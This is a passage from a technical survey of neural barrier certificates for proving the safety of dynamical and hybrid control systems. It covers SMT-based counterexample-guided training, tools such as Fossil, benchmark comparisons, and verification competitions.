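The last term should apply only where B = 0, but a random sample almost never lands there. Training therefore applies the term to every sample in a belt around the barrier, where B is between -β and β. The belt can still be thin enough that few samples fall in it. For B = x² - 2 and β = 0.05, it covers about 1.2% of the interval from -3 to 3, or about six of 500 random samples.

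Training can also bring the last term to zero by finding a B whose belt contains no samples, and Peruffo and colleagues saw this happen whatever the value of β. They replaced the penalty with a capped reward. A sample in the belt lowers the loss if its Ḃ is negative and adds nothing if its Ḃ is clearly positive, so training favours a belt with many samples. In their experiments the belt includes every sample with B ≥ -0.1, with no upper limit, so training also favours a negative Ḃ on the whole unsafe side.

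The training loss also includes a small reward for initial and unsafe samples where the barrier already has the right sign. Without this reward, training stops as soon as the samples barely pass, and the solver easily finds violations between them.

### What Z3 and dReal decide

The solver takes the negated conditions and looks for an initial state with B > 0, an unsafe state with B ≤ 0, or a state with B = 0 and Ḃ > 0. If no such state exists, the three conditions hold everywhere. The third condition is still the weak inequality, Ḃ ≤ 0 where B = 0, so passing this check does not by itself exclude cases like B = x³.

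A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over the logical structure of a formula, its "and"s and "or"s, with a procedure for the arithmetic inside it. It returns "satisfiable", usually with a solution, or "unsatisfiable". For polynomial formulas, both answers from the solver Z3 are exact. Z3 cannot handle exponentials, sines or tanh units, so Peruffo and colleagues use another solver, dReal, for models that contain them.

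dReal divides the state space into boxes and computes guaranteed bounds on each expression over each box. Take the candidate B = x² - 2 and search for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0, the strict version of the check. Over the whole interval from -3 to 3, Ḃ = -2x² ranges from -18 to 0, which doesn't exclude a solution. Splitting the interval into five pieces does:

- From -1 to 1, B is at most -1, so it is never 0.
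- From -3 to -2 and from 2 to 3, B is at least 2, so it is never 0.
- From -2 to -1 and from 1 to 2, Ḃ is at most -2, so it is never 0 or more.

The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the proof covers every real number in the interval. The method is the same in more dimensions, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

If some boxes survive down to a chosen precision δ, dReal stops and returns "δ-satisfiable". A weakened formula, in which each equation or inequality may be off by up to δ, then has a solution, but the original formula may not. For example, the valid certificate B = -x for ẋ = x has Ḃ = 0 at the barrier. A violation requires Ḃ > 0, but 0 is within δ of being positive, so dReal may report one.

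In the CEGIS loop, a false alarm from the solver adds a harmless sample and requires another round of training. It cannot let an invalid certificate through, because the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers are always correct. Peruffo and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁶, so false alarms arise only for candidates that nearly violate a condition. The solver could still reject a valid certificate every time if it has no slack, as with -x.

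### Getting more from each check

The condition on Ḃ is the slowest to check because Ḃ is a more complicated expression than B and the set B = 0 is thin. Peruffo and colleagues therefore check the signs of B on the initial and unsafe states first. If either check fails, they return to training without testing Ḃ.

If the test of Ḃ runs out of time, the solver searches instead for a state in the band |B| < 0.05 with Ḃ > 0. This is usually easier, but the state it finds may be off the barrier and therefore another false alarm. If no such state exists, the proof is stronger than the original one, because B cannot rise anywhere in the band and so no trajectory can cross the band upward. The x³ counterexample fails this test because its Ḃ is positive right beside the barrier.

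A single counterexample often gives the network little to learn from. Finding another with the solver means excluding the first point and solving again, which is slow. Peruffo and colleagues instead sample random points around the counterexample and move each one along the gradient of B or Ḃ to make the violation worse. In the toy system, where B = x - 1.5 failed at x = -2, these steps lead towards x = -3, where B is -4.5. The gradients are quick to compute because B is a network.

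### Training first and checking once

Zhao and colleagues train on a fixed grid and run the solver only at the end. Their grids over the state space have 65,536 points for two state variables and 2,097,152 for three. They limit how steep B can be so that the grid points nearest the barrier should fall inside the belt. For grid spacing δₓ and n state variables, they aim for a gradient no longer than β/(δₓ√n). When B gets too steep, they scale the network down, which is harmless because a positive multiple of a barrier certificate is also a barrier certificate.

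The limit reduces the risk of a false barrier but doesn't eliminate it, so the proof has to come from the final check. In one two-dimensional example, the formula gives a limit of about 1.6, but the limit used was 6, so the belt could still pass between grid points.

To make that check easier, Zhao and colleagues designed the Bent ReLU, x/2 + √(x²/4 + 0.0001), a smooth activation that stays within 0.01 of the ReLU. They enclose it between linear pieces and pass the problem to iSAT3, another interval-based solver. The enclosure adds some error, so a valid certificate may fail the check if it has too little slack. They therefore increase the margins τ and continue training from the same weights before the final check. Larger margins give the network more room for error everywhere but, unlike the counterexamples in CEGIS, don't show where a violation is.

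### How much faster is the loop?

Peruffo and colleagues compared the two methods on four models. The obstacle model describes an aircraft that flies at constant speed in two dimensions and turns to avoid a round obstacle. The table gives the times they reported.

| Model (state variables) | Peruffo: samples | Peruffo: learning | Peruffo: checking | Zhao: samples | Zhao: learning | Zhao: checking |
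|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (2) | 500 | 27.2 s | 0.04 s | 65,000 | 54.9 s | 20.8 s |
| Exponential (2) | 500 | 13.9 s | 0.01 s | 65,000 | 234.0 s | 11.3 s |
| Polynomial (2) | 1,000 | 64.3 s | 0.02 s | 65,000 | 1,731.0 s | 635.3 s |
| Obstacle (3) | 500 | 19.6 s | 0.01 s | 2.1 million | 3,165.3 s | 1,003.3 s |

On the obstacle model, Peruffo and colleagues' method learned about 160 times faster than Zhao and colleagues' and used about 4,000 times fewer initial samples. The difference in checking time is even larger, but the times were measured on different machines. Zhao and colleagues' published code did not include the check, so Peruffo and colleagues copied the checking times from the earlier paper, which they note used much more powerful hardware.

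Peruffo and colleagues say they re-ran the learning, but two of the four learning times, 3,165.3 and 1,731.0 seconds, match the published averages to the last digit shown, so they probably come from the earlier paper too. On the other two models, the new runs were much faster than the published averages of 341 and 637 seconds. A new run on the obstacle model might also have been faster, which would narrow the gap.

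Counterexamples cannot explain the whole speed-up either. In all 100 repeated runs on the Darboux and obstacle models, the first candidate passed, so the solver never returned a counterexample. The speed-up on those two models must come from other differences, such as the smaller sample, the loss and the polynomial activations. The exponential and polynomial models took two rounds in every run, so counterexamples did contribute there. Among the paper's benchmarks, only a switched system ever took more than two rounds.

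Zhao and colleagues also check the strict condition, so part of their extra checking time may go toward a stronger guarantee. Differences in the networks and solvers probably account for more of the extra time.

None of these models has a neural controller. The aircraft, for example, steers by a fixed formula with sines, cosines and a fraction. The experiments therefore measure the computation needed to learn a neural certificate, but not the extra computation needed when the closed loop contains a neural network.

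### Linear certificates in four to eight dimensions

Peruffo and colleagues also tested linear differential equations with four, six and eight state variables. For the eight-dimensional model, learning took 95.8 seconds and checking took 74.6 seconds. The certificate network has two hidden units with γ = 1, so it is linear and its barrier is flat, like a plane in three dimensions.

When B and the dynamics are linear and the domain is a ball, checking the condition on Ḃ means finding the maximum of a linear function on a flat slice of the ball, which a short formula gives. Z3 uses a general method instead, and its checking time rose from 0.17 seconds in four dimensions to 1.30 in six and 74.6 in eight. A curved neural certificate would probably be much harder to check, so these results are little evidence of how the method scales for non-linear systems.

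There is also a problem with the sets as printed. The domain is a ball of radius 4 around the origin, and the unsafe set is a small ball around the point whose coordinates are all -2. In n dimensions, that point is 2√n from the origin:

| State variables | Distance to centre of unsafe ball | Unsafe ball, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | partly inside the domain |
| 6 | 4.90 | entirely outside |
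| 8 | 5.66 | entirely outside |

The text gives the unsafe ball a radius of 0.16, while the formula for the eight-dimensional model implies 0.4. With either radius, the ball is outside the domain in six and eight dimensions. The safety result is then trivial, because the barrier theorem covers only trajectories that stay in the domain. The formula for the eight-dimensional model implies an even smaller domain, with radius 2, which excludes the initial ball as well.

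The solver may have used a larger domain than the one printed, but it probably did not check the condition on the whole space. A linear function stays at or below 0 on an infinite flat barrier only if it is constant there, and trained weights would almost never make it exactly constant. The proof therefore depends on which bounded domain the program used.

### An earlier loop with neural controllers

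Two years earlier, researchers at Toyota and the University of Southern California had used a similar loop to verify a car with a neural controller, in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018). A network with one hidden layer of tanh units steers the car along a straight path at constant speed. The state has two variables, the car's distance from the path and the error in its heading.

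The certificate has the form B(x) = W(x) - ℓ, where W is a quadratic polynomial rather than a network and ℓ is a constant. The method first simulates the car and uses linear programming to find a W that is positive and decreases along the simulated trajectories. dReal then checks that W decreases at every state between the initial and unsafe sets. If dReal finds a violation, the method simulates a new trajectory from that state and solves the linear program again. Finally, the method looks for an ℓ such that the ellipse W = ℓ encloses the initial set without touching the unsafe set, and dReal checks this too.

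The total time, averaged over 30 runs, did not rise steadily with the size of the controller:

| Hidden units in the controller | Average dReal query on W | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 s | 55 s |
| 100 | 4.1 s | 35 s |
| 300 | 379.8 s | 746 s |
| 500 | 379.4 s | 643 s |
| 700 | 19.1 s | 76 s |
| 1,000 | 50.4 s | 153 s |

dReal can therefore handle a wide neural controller in two dimensions, but its speed is hard to predict. The network with 300 units took almost five times as long as the one with 1,000. The experiments do not test deeper controllers or more state variables, where the number of boxes could become a much bigger problem.

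The paper's proof also assumes that the controller installed in the car has exactly the weights and functions given to the solver, dReal. MATLAB, which runs the simulations, may treat exponentials and decimal constants slightly differently from dReal, but this does not matter because the simulations only suggest candidates.

### Why the loop may never end

Each round of training can change all of a network's weights, so correcting B at one state may make it wrong at another. Because there are infinitely many states, the loop can continue forever even if a valid certificate exists. Chen and colleagues address this by freezing most of the network after training and adjusting only the last layer.

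One discrete-time condition requires B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ γB(x) at every state, where γ ≥ 0 is a fixed number. Take the closed loop x' = 0.5x, with initial states between -1 and 1 and unsafe states where |x| ≥ 2. Suppose the frozen part of the network computes x², so B(x) = cx² + b and only c and b can change. At any given state, each barrier condition is a linear inequality in c and b. The candidate c = 1, b = -5 fails at the unsafe state x = 2, where B must be positive but is -1. This counterexample rules out every pair with 4c + b ≤ 0.

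Each counterexample cuts away part of the space of possible last layers. Chen and colleagues choose the next candidate at the analytic centre of the remaining region, the point that maximises the product of the slacks in all the inequalities so far. A cut there removes a large part of the region, while a candidate near the edge might lead to a cut that removes almost nothing.

The network can also produce several functions B₁, ..., Bₘ, which form a vector B. The step condition becomes B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ A·B(x) in every entry, where A is a matrix with no negative entries. If every function is at most 0 at the start, they all stay at most 0. One chosen function must be positive at every unsafe state, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Two linear functions can be enough for a system that would otherwise need a quadratic certificate.

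If the last layer has M inputs and m outputs, it has m(M + 1) parameters. If the valid choices of these parameters contain a ball of radius ε, the method finds a valid certificate in at most a constant times (m(M + 1))²/ε² rounds. This guarantee is weak in practice. One network in the experiments has 55 parameters in its last layer, so for ε = 0.01 the bound is about 30 million rounds, times the constant. Nobody knows ε in advance, and each round may need a slow check.

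The guarantee also applies only while A and the earlier layers stay fixed. If no valid last layer exists for them, the program has to retrain the whole network, and nothing limits how often that can happen. Before retraining, it shrinks the old weights and adds random noise, because networks that continue training from unchanged old weights often generalise worse.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two systems with ReLU controllers, a double integrator (a point mass with position and velocity) and a six-dimensional quadrotor. They used two verifiers, one based on mixed-integer programming and the other, α,β-CROWN, on bound propagation. They ran each version eight times, for up to two hours per run. The table shows how many runs found a certificate.

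| System | Verifier | With last-layer tuning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Mixed-integer programming | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Double integrator | α,β-CROWN | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Quadrotor | Mixed-integer programming | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Quadrotor | α,β-CROWN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

With only eight runs each, the difference between five and three successes could easily be due to chance. The difference between six and one is more convincing. But even with the tuning, three of the eight runs with mixed-integer programming failed on a system with just two state variables. The guarantee makes the loop more reliable, but one still can't count on it to succeed within a fixed time.

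### Changing the network or the check

Some later methods avoid the SMT solver. Zhao, Qi and colleagues keep the loop but give the network a special structure that makes verification easier (*Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems*). Kranzlmüller and colleagues need no separate check because their training already uses guaranteed bounds.

In *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues keep dReal but change the network. Each connection applies a sum of sines and cosines with learned coefficients, replacing the fixed activation in each unit. If dReal still finds counterexamples after about ten rounds, their tool KAN4BC switches to a check based on the slack at the sampled states and a Lipschitz constant.

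As printed, the theorem behind this second check has a gap. It uses the Lipschitz constant of B for all three conditions, but the third condition concerns Ḃ, which can change much faster. For ẋ = 1 and B(x) = 0.01 sin(100x), the slope of B is at most 1, but the slope of Ḃ = cos(100x) reaches 100. The published results don't appear to depend on this theorem, because all seven certificates passed within four rounds, before the tool would switch to the second check.

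None of the seven models has a neural controller. KAN4BC solved all of them within the one-hour limit, the slowest in about 300 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also ran Fossil 2.0, a later tool that pairs neural certificates with SMT solvers, with five activations. On the obstacle model, it succeeded in 125 seconds with tanh units but failed with quadratic ones, although Peruffo and colleagues had solved this model in about 20 seconds with a quadratic network. On a version of the polynomial model with a slightly different domain, Fossil 2.0 failed with all five activations, while KAN4BC took 66 seconds. Peruffo and colleagues had needed about as long with a ten-layer tanh network, whereas the networks in this comparison had one hidden layer of 15 units.

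## Fossil and other software tools, and their benchmarks

Fossil is a tool that trains and checks certificates in a loop, and engineers can run it on their own models. The first version, released in 2021 by a team that included Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, handled differential equations and could prove stability and safety. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a second version that also handles discrete-time systems, proves five more properties, and can train a neural controller along with the certificate.

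### From input to answer

The user describes the problem in a short configuration file or a Python script. Take the system

ẋ₁ = x₂ - x₁³,  ẋ₂ = u,

which Edwards and colleagues use to demonstrate a stability proof. It also makes a small safety problem:

| Input | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | x₂ - x₁³ and u, in continuous time |
| Property | safety |
| Domain | disc of radius 1.5 around the origin |
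| Initial set | disc of radius 0.5 around the origin |
| Unsafe set | disc of radius 0.2 around (0.8, 0.5) |
| Training samples | 1,000 from each set |
| Certificate network | one hidden layer of 5 units that square their input |
| Controller network | one hidden layer of 5 linear units, one output |
| Solver | Z3 |

This system needs a controller. If u = 0, x₂ never changes, and a trajectory starting at (0, 0.5) drifts towards (0.79, 0.5), which is inside the unsafe disc.

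Suppose training produces the controller u = -x₁ - x₂ and the candidate B = x₁² + x₂² - 0.36. B is at most -0.11 on the initial set and at least 0.19 on the unsafe set. Its Lie derivative is

Ḃ = 2x₁(x₂ - x₁³) + 2x₂(-x₁ - x₂) = -2x₁⁴ - 2x₂²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin, and so on the whole circle B = 0. Z3 finds no violation, and Fossil answers yes. It can also return the certificate and the controller.

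Fossil stops after a set number of rounds, ten by default. If it hasn't found a certificate by then, it reports failure, but the system may still be safe.

*Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) describes Fossil's check with the strict condition rather than the weak one in Peruffo and colleagues' paper.

In the Python interface, the user writes the dynamics twice, once for training and once for the solver. A mistake in the solver's version produces a valid proof about the wrong system, while one in the training version only makes the search harder.

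### Training the controller with the certificate

Fossil trains the controller with a separate loss, which uses the cosine of the angle between the state x and its velocity f(x, u). The cosine is -1 when the state moves straight towards the origin. At the state (0, 0.5) in the example, u = 0 gives a cosine of 0, while u = -0.5 gives the velocity (0.5, -0.5) and a cosine of about -0.71. The loss is therefore lower for u = -0.5.

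This loss does not depend on the candidate certificate. It suits problems where the system should move towards the origin, and Edwards and colleagues assume that any goal set contains the origin. But if the unsafe set lies between the initial set and the origin, the loss favours a controller that steers the system into the unsafe set. The solver would still reject the false certificate, so the search would fail rather than produce a false proof.

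A control barrier function leaves the choice of input open. At the barrier state (0.36, 0.48), the Lie derivative in the example is about 0.312 + 0.96u. If we use B as a control barrier function, any input below about -0.325 is acceptable there, and a filter picks one while the system runs. Fossil's proof instead covers a single controller, which applies -0.84 at that state. This controller needs no optimisation at run time, and the solver doesn't have to check whether a suitable input exists at each state.

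The tool nncontroller, from *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, ties the controller and certificate networks together more closely by training both with one loss. This loss is built from the three barrier conditions for the closed loop and does not refer to the origin. Since Ḃ depends on both networks, training on a violation of its condition changes both. The controller learns to push the system inward at the barrier, and the barrier moves to where the controller already pushes inward.

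A barrier certificate doesn't require the controller to drive well. In one experiment, the controller had to steer a car along a straight path and keep it within 5 units of the path. The first verified controller was safe, but in simulation the car settled far from the path. Extra loss terms fixed this by penalising any state away from the target where the system almost stops moving.

The other difficulty was fast motion. A fast-moving system can have a very negative Ḃ even if it crosses the barrier at a shallow angle. The solver, iSAT3, uses an approximate gradient of B, and at a shallow angle a small error in the gradient's direction can flip the sign of Ḃ. To address this, training also used Ḃ divided by the lengths of the gradient and the velocity, which depends only on the angle between them.

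If the final check fails, the user raises the margins and trains further, as in Zhao and colleagues' method for certificates alone. The learning times below are averages over five runs, and every controller has one hidden layer of five ReLU units.

| System | State variables | Learning | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a path | 2 | 26 s | 8 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 s | 15 s |
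| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 s | 5 s |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 s | 1,345 s |
| Academic 3D model | 3 | 891 s | 6,071 s |

The checks took seconds with two state variables, but 22 and 101 minutes with three. The equations also differ, so dimension may not explain the whole increase. Still, a method that needs over an hour for three variables and a five-unit controller is unlikely to scale to much larger systems.

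### Seven properties

Fossil 2.0 supports seven properties: stability, region of attraction, safety, stable-while-avoid, reach-while-avoid, reach-and-stay-while-avoid, and reach-avoid-remain. Safety has the same meaning as in the earlier sections.

Reach-while-avoid requires every trajectory from the initial set to enter a goal set within a finite time and to avoid the unsafe set until then. After that, the trajectory may leave the goal set and even enter the unsafe set.

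One way to prove reach-while-avoid is to require B to fall at some minimum rate at every state where B ≤ 0 outside the goal. In the example above, let the goal be the disc of radius 0.1 around the origin. Between that disc and the barrier, Ḃ is at most -0.0002. B starts at -0.11 or less and equals -0.35 at the edge of the goal, so it can fall by at most 0.24. The state therefore reaches the goal within 1,200 time units. The real system takes only a few time units, but this very loose bound is enough for the proof.

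### How reliably Fossil finds a proof

Edwards and colleagues ran both versions ten times on each of two safety benchmarks with two state variables, using the same network shapes. The times are averages over successful runs.

| Benchmark | Certificate network | Success, 1.0 | Time, 1.0 | Success, 2.0 | Time, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barr1 | 5 sigmoid units | 10% | 100.2 s | 100% | 7.1 s |
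| Barr3 | 2 layers of 10 sigmoid units | 50% | 101.7 s | 100% | 29.4 s |

The gain in reliability is large even for ten runs. The speed-up on Barr1 is less certain because version 1.0 succeeded only once. Edwards and colleagues attribute the improvements to a better loss function, better communication between training and solver, and leaner code, but they did not test these changes separately. On two stability benchmarks, the success rates did not change.

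They also tested version 2.0 on 17 problems that cover all seven properties. These are the ones for safety and reach-while-avoid:

| Property | State variables | Control inputs | Success | Average time | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 0 | 70% | 124.3 s | 31.6 s |
| Safety | 3 | 1 | 90% | 12.3 s | 2.4 s |
| Safety, discrete time | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Safety, discrete time | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
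| Reach-while-avoid | 3 | 0 | 90% | 15.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Reach-while-avoid | 2 | 1 | 100% | 6.6 s | 3.0 s |

The eight-variable result is less impressive than it looks because its certificate network has only linear units, so its barrier is flat. Even with this simple barrier, three of the ten runs failed, and the others spent about three quarters of their time on verification.

The same system has no controller. Nine of the 17 problems do have one, but those nine have at most three state variables. Every control network has a single hidden layer of fewer than ten units, and some have linear units, which makes them linear controllers. These results show that joint training works on small problems, but they are little evidence about controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as the five-layer networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

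### Fossil today

*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2026), a journal article with the same main title, describes the current release, version 2.1. The release is free software under a BSD licence and has a ready-made Docker image, so users don't have to install it themselves. The article gives no new measurements. According to the article, the SMT solver is the main limit on scale, and the size of the certificate network is also a limit. None of the team's published results has more than eight state variables. Fossil still handles only deterministic models, but the team plans to extend it to other kinds.

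Researchers use Fossil mostly as a baseline for new methods, but Abate and colleagues used it to produce training data. They wanted to compute certificates for a self-driving car while it drives, and Fossil is too slow for that. So they ran Fossil in advance on many initial sets and trained a second network to map an initial set to the coefficients of a certificate. They started each run from the previous solution so that similar initial sets would get similar coefficients, which makes the mapping easier to learn.

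On the road, the network proposes a certificate and an SMT solver checks it. If no valid certificate arrives in time, the car switches to a safe controller or stops. With the network, which was trained for ten hours on a laptop, 99% of attempts yielded a certificate, compared with 78% for Fossil alone. The guarantee holds only while the car stays within a working region estimated from simulations.

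### Other tools

SOSTOOLS is a general MATLAB toolbox for sum-of-squares programs, in which the user writes out the barrier conditions. *PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) automates this step for barrier certificates. It tries polynomials of degree 2, 4, 6 and so on in parallel, and for deterministic systems it stops at the first success. The search always ends because the list of degrees is finite, whereas a counterexample loop may never end. However, PRoTECT imposes a stricter condition to keep each problem convex. In discrete time, for instance, B must not increase at any state in the domain.

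F4CS uses genetic programming to evolve formulas for the controller and certificate. LyZNet, from 2024, learns neural Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V proves that an equilibrium is stable. It is 0 at the equilibrium, and everywhere else it is positive and decreases along trajectories. V can also prove safety if some level c separates the initial set from the unsafe set, because B = V - c is then a barrier certificate.

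The newest tools include KAN4BC, the Fourier-network tool of Zhang and colleagues, and the method of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, which trains on guaranteed bounds within the MATLAB toolbox CORA. *Hyperlyve* (2026) certifies the stability of deep ReLU networks exactly. The table also includes SynNBC, by Zhao, Qi and colleagues.

| Tool | Dynamics | Certificate | Verifier | Sound? | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
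| Fossil | deterministic, including non-polynomial | neural network | Z3, dReal or CVC5 | yes | version 2.1, article in 2026 |
| nncontroller | differential equations with a neural controller | neural network | iSAT3 | yes | prototype from 2020 |
| SOSTOOLS | polynomial | polynomial | semidefinite solver | only up to rounding | version 3.00 in 2013, 4.00 in 2021 |
| PRoTECT | polynomial, deterministic or random | polynomial | semidefinite solver | only up to rounding | open source since 2024 |
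| F4CS | hybrid and sampled-data | polynomial | SMT solver | yes | papers from 2018 and 2020 |
| LyZNet | differential equations | neural Lyapunov function | dReal | yes | released in 2024 |
| SynNBC | polynomial | polynomial neural network | semidefinite solver | only up to rounding | paper from 2023 |
| KAN4BC | differential equations | Fourier network | dReal | yes, when dReal makes the final check | paper from 2025 |
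| Set-based training (CORA) | differential equations | neural network | bounds computed during training | yes, in exact arithmetic | code due in the next CORA release |

Edwards and colleagues list SOSTOOLS as unsound, which is fair for its raw output but not if an exact solver checks the polynomial afterwards.

The evidence on which approach is faster is more mixed than supporters of either suggest. Edwards and colleagues (2026) write in one place that Fossil 1.0 outperformed sum-of-squares tools and in another that the results were comparable. The comparison by Kranzlmüller and colleagues supports the second description. Both Fossil and PRoTECT solved six of the 13 problems, and each was faster on three of those six.

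### The small models that everyone uses

Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran four tools on those 13 problems, ten times each. The table shows eight of the problems, with average times in seconds and Fossil's success rate where it was below 100%. The last column gives the shape of the barrier that set-based training used.

| Model (state variables) | Fossil | PRoTECT | SynNBC | Set-based training | Barrier |
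|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (2) | 5.7 (90%) | failed | failed | 5.2 | curved |
| Exponential (2) | 0.1 | failed | failed | 19.0 | curved |
| Polynomial (2) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | curved |
| Lyapunov (3) | 0.5 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | curved |
| Peruffo (4) | 9.9 | 0.8 | 11.6 | 0.5 | flat |
| Peruffo (6) | 12.2 (70%) | 7.7 | 6.3 | 3.1 | flat |
| Peruffo (8) | 47.7 (80%) | 67.8 | 25.6 | 1.0 | flat |
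| Ratschan (9) | 1.6 | failed | failed | 1.1 | flat |

Set-based training succeeded in every run. Fossil was faster on four of the 13 problems, including the exponential model, where it was almost 200 times faster, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues call it consistently slower. Fossil ran on a more powerful computer, so small differences in speed mean little.

Some failures come from the limited input formats a tool accepts. The unsafe set of the Darboux model is the region x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0, which has a curved edge. Kranzlmüller and colleagues explain that PRoTECT and SynNBC failed because they accept only box-shaped sets. A sum-of-squares program can use the inequality directly, so the result is weak evidence about the underlying method.

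Models with the same name can be different problems. Fossil 2.0 failed on Zhang and colleagues' polynomial model, but it succeeded ten times out of ten in about a second on the version whose initial and unsafe sets are boxes. Times from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the tool and the benchmark's name are the same.

The last column shows that every problem with more than three state variables has a flat certificate, so the benchmarks do not test whether any tool can find and check a curved one in higher dimensions. The nine-variable model is also simpler than its size suggests, because it consists of four copies of the same two-variable oscillator and one variable that increases at a nearly constant rate.

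The problem with the eight-variable Peruffo model is that its safety is trivial. The model is a chain in which each variable is the rate of change of the one before, and the last variable changes at a rate set by a weighted sum of all eight. Every coordinate starts near 1, where this rate is about -14,400, so the last variable leaves the domain, a box from -2.2 to 2.2 in each coordinate, in less than 0.0003 time units. The other seven have hardly moved by then, and the unsafe set requires all eight to be at most -1.8. Finding a certificate still takes work, because the condition on Ḃ applies to the whole barrier, including states that the system never visits.

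None of the 13 models has a neural controller, and neither does the obstacle model from the previous section. *BarrierBench* (2025) is a newer collection for testing language models.

### Two competitions

Larger controllers appear in ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Its category for neural controllers includes a cruise control system and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The category has realistic problems, but it has produced little evidence about barrier certificates because the entrants have mostly computed reachable sets over a fixed time. Running the certificate tools on these models would be an obvious next experiment.

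VNN-COMP, the yearly contest for neural network verifiers, includes certificate verification. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) introduces a stability problem for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A small ReLU network controls it, and the certificate is a quadratic Lyapunov function. Each question covers a randomly chosen part of the state space, sized so that verifiers can answer it before the timeout.

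The version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) replaces the quadrotor's equations with a ReLU network trained to imitate them. This lets verifiers without support for sines and cosines take part. However, a proof then applies to this approximation, and it extends to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

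Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) keep this version in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its questions concern random rings of states, where V lies between two values c₁ and c₂. In continuous time, this is close to a barrier condition, because if V falls throughout the ring, no trajectory can cross it outward, and V - c is a barrier certificate for any suitable c between c₁ and c₂. In discrete time, a trajectory could jump over the ring in a single step.

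The contest supplies the controller and the certificate, so it tests only how well a tool checks certificates. A tool could do well and still be useless for finding them. The time limits are also short, at most six hours for all the questions in a benchmark combined.

Unlike the barrier benchmarks, VNN-COMP penalises wrong proofs. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the submitted counterexample. If the counterexample violates the property without any numerical tolerance, the tool that reported a proof receives the penalty.

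By contrast, all 13 systems in the comparison by Kranzlmüller and colleagues are safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score. Adding unsafe variants would fix this, and they are easy to make. Removing the controller from the first example in this section makes the system unsafe, with the trajectory from (0, 0.5) as a counterexample.

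## Switched and hybrid systems

A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with sudden changes. A thermostat switches a heater on and off, and the room temperature follows a different differential equation in each case. In a walking robot, the joint velocities change almost instantly when a foot hits the ground.

A model of such a system has four parts:

- Modes, such as "heater on" and "heater off", each with a region of states in which it can operate.
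- A flow for each mode m, which is the differential equation ẋ = fₘ(x) that the state follows in that mode.
- Guards. The guard from mode m to mode k is the set of states at which the system can jump from m to k.
- Resets. If the system jumps at state x, the reset r gives the new state r(x).

In a switched system, a jump changes only the mode, so r(x) = x. The thermostat is a switched system because turning on the heater doesn't instantly change the room's temperature. For the robot, r(x) differs from x because the impact changes its velocities.

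### Barrier conditions with jumps

A state can be harmless in one mode and dangerous in another, so Prajna and Jadbabaie use a separate function Bₘ for each mode. With the strict flow condition, the functions form a barrier certificate if they meet four conditions:

- Bₘ(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x of mode m.
- Bₘ(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x of mode m.
- Ḃₘ(x) < 0 wherever Bₘ(x) = 0 in the region of mode m.
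- If x is in the guard from m to k and Bₘ(x) ≤ 0, then Bₖ(r(x)) ≤ 0.

The proof for continuous systems applies between jumps. At a jump, the last condition ensures that the next mode also starts with its function at most 0. By induction on the number of jumps, every state that the system reaches after finitely many jumps is safe. As Dai and colleagues point out, this requires the condition to cover every jump the system can make.

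Take ẋ = -x and B = x² - 1 again, and suppose the system can also jump from x to 2x whenever |x| ≤ 0.5. Every jump lands between -1 and 1, so B is still valid. If the guard extends to |x| ≤ 0.6, a jump from 0.6 lands at 1.2, where B is 0.44, so the jump condition fails.

The jump condition is not convex, because the states it applies to depend on Bₘ. Prajna and Jadbabaie's convex alternative is Bₖ(r(x)) ≤ σBₘ(x) for a fixed σ ≥ 0. Setting σ = 1 forbids jumps that increase the barrier function's value, while σ = 0 requires every jump to land where Bₖ ≤ 0, even if it starts where Bₘ > 0. In the example with guard |x| ≤ 0.5, only σ = 0 works, because the jump from 0.5 raises B from -0.75 to 0. The full convex version also requires Ḃₘ ≤ 0 throughout each mode, which Kong and colleagues consider too restrictive to be useful for hybrid systems.

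### Controllers that act at intervals

A neural controller on a digital computer reads the state at intervals and holds its output constant in between, so it introduces jumps even if the physical system has none.

As an example, consider the system ẋ = u with the controller u = -x, initial states between -1 and 1, and unsafe states where |x| ≥ 2. If the controller acts continuously, the closed loop is ẋ = -x and B = x² - 1 is a valid certificate. If the controller instead holds each input for 2.5 time units, the system can reach an unsafe state. From x = 1, the controller applies u = -1 and the state moves to -1.5. It then applies u = 1.5 and the state moves to 2.25.

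To catch this, we can model the closed loop as a hybrid system with one mode and the state (x, u, τ), where τ is the time since the last sample. The flow is ẋ = u, u̇ = 0 and τ̇ = 1. When τ reaches the holding time h, a jump leaves x unchanged and sets u to -x and τ to 0.

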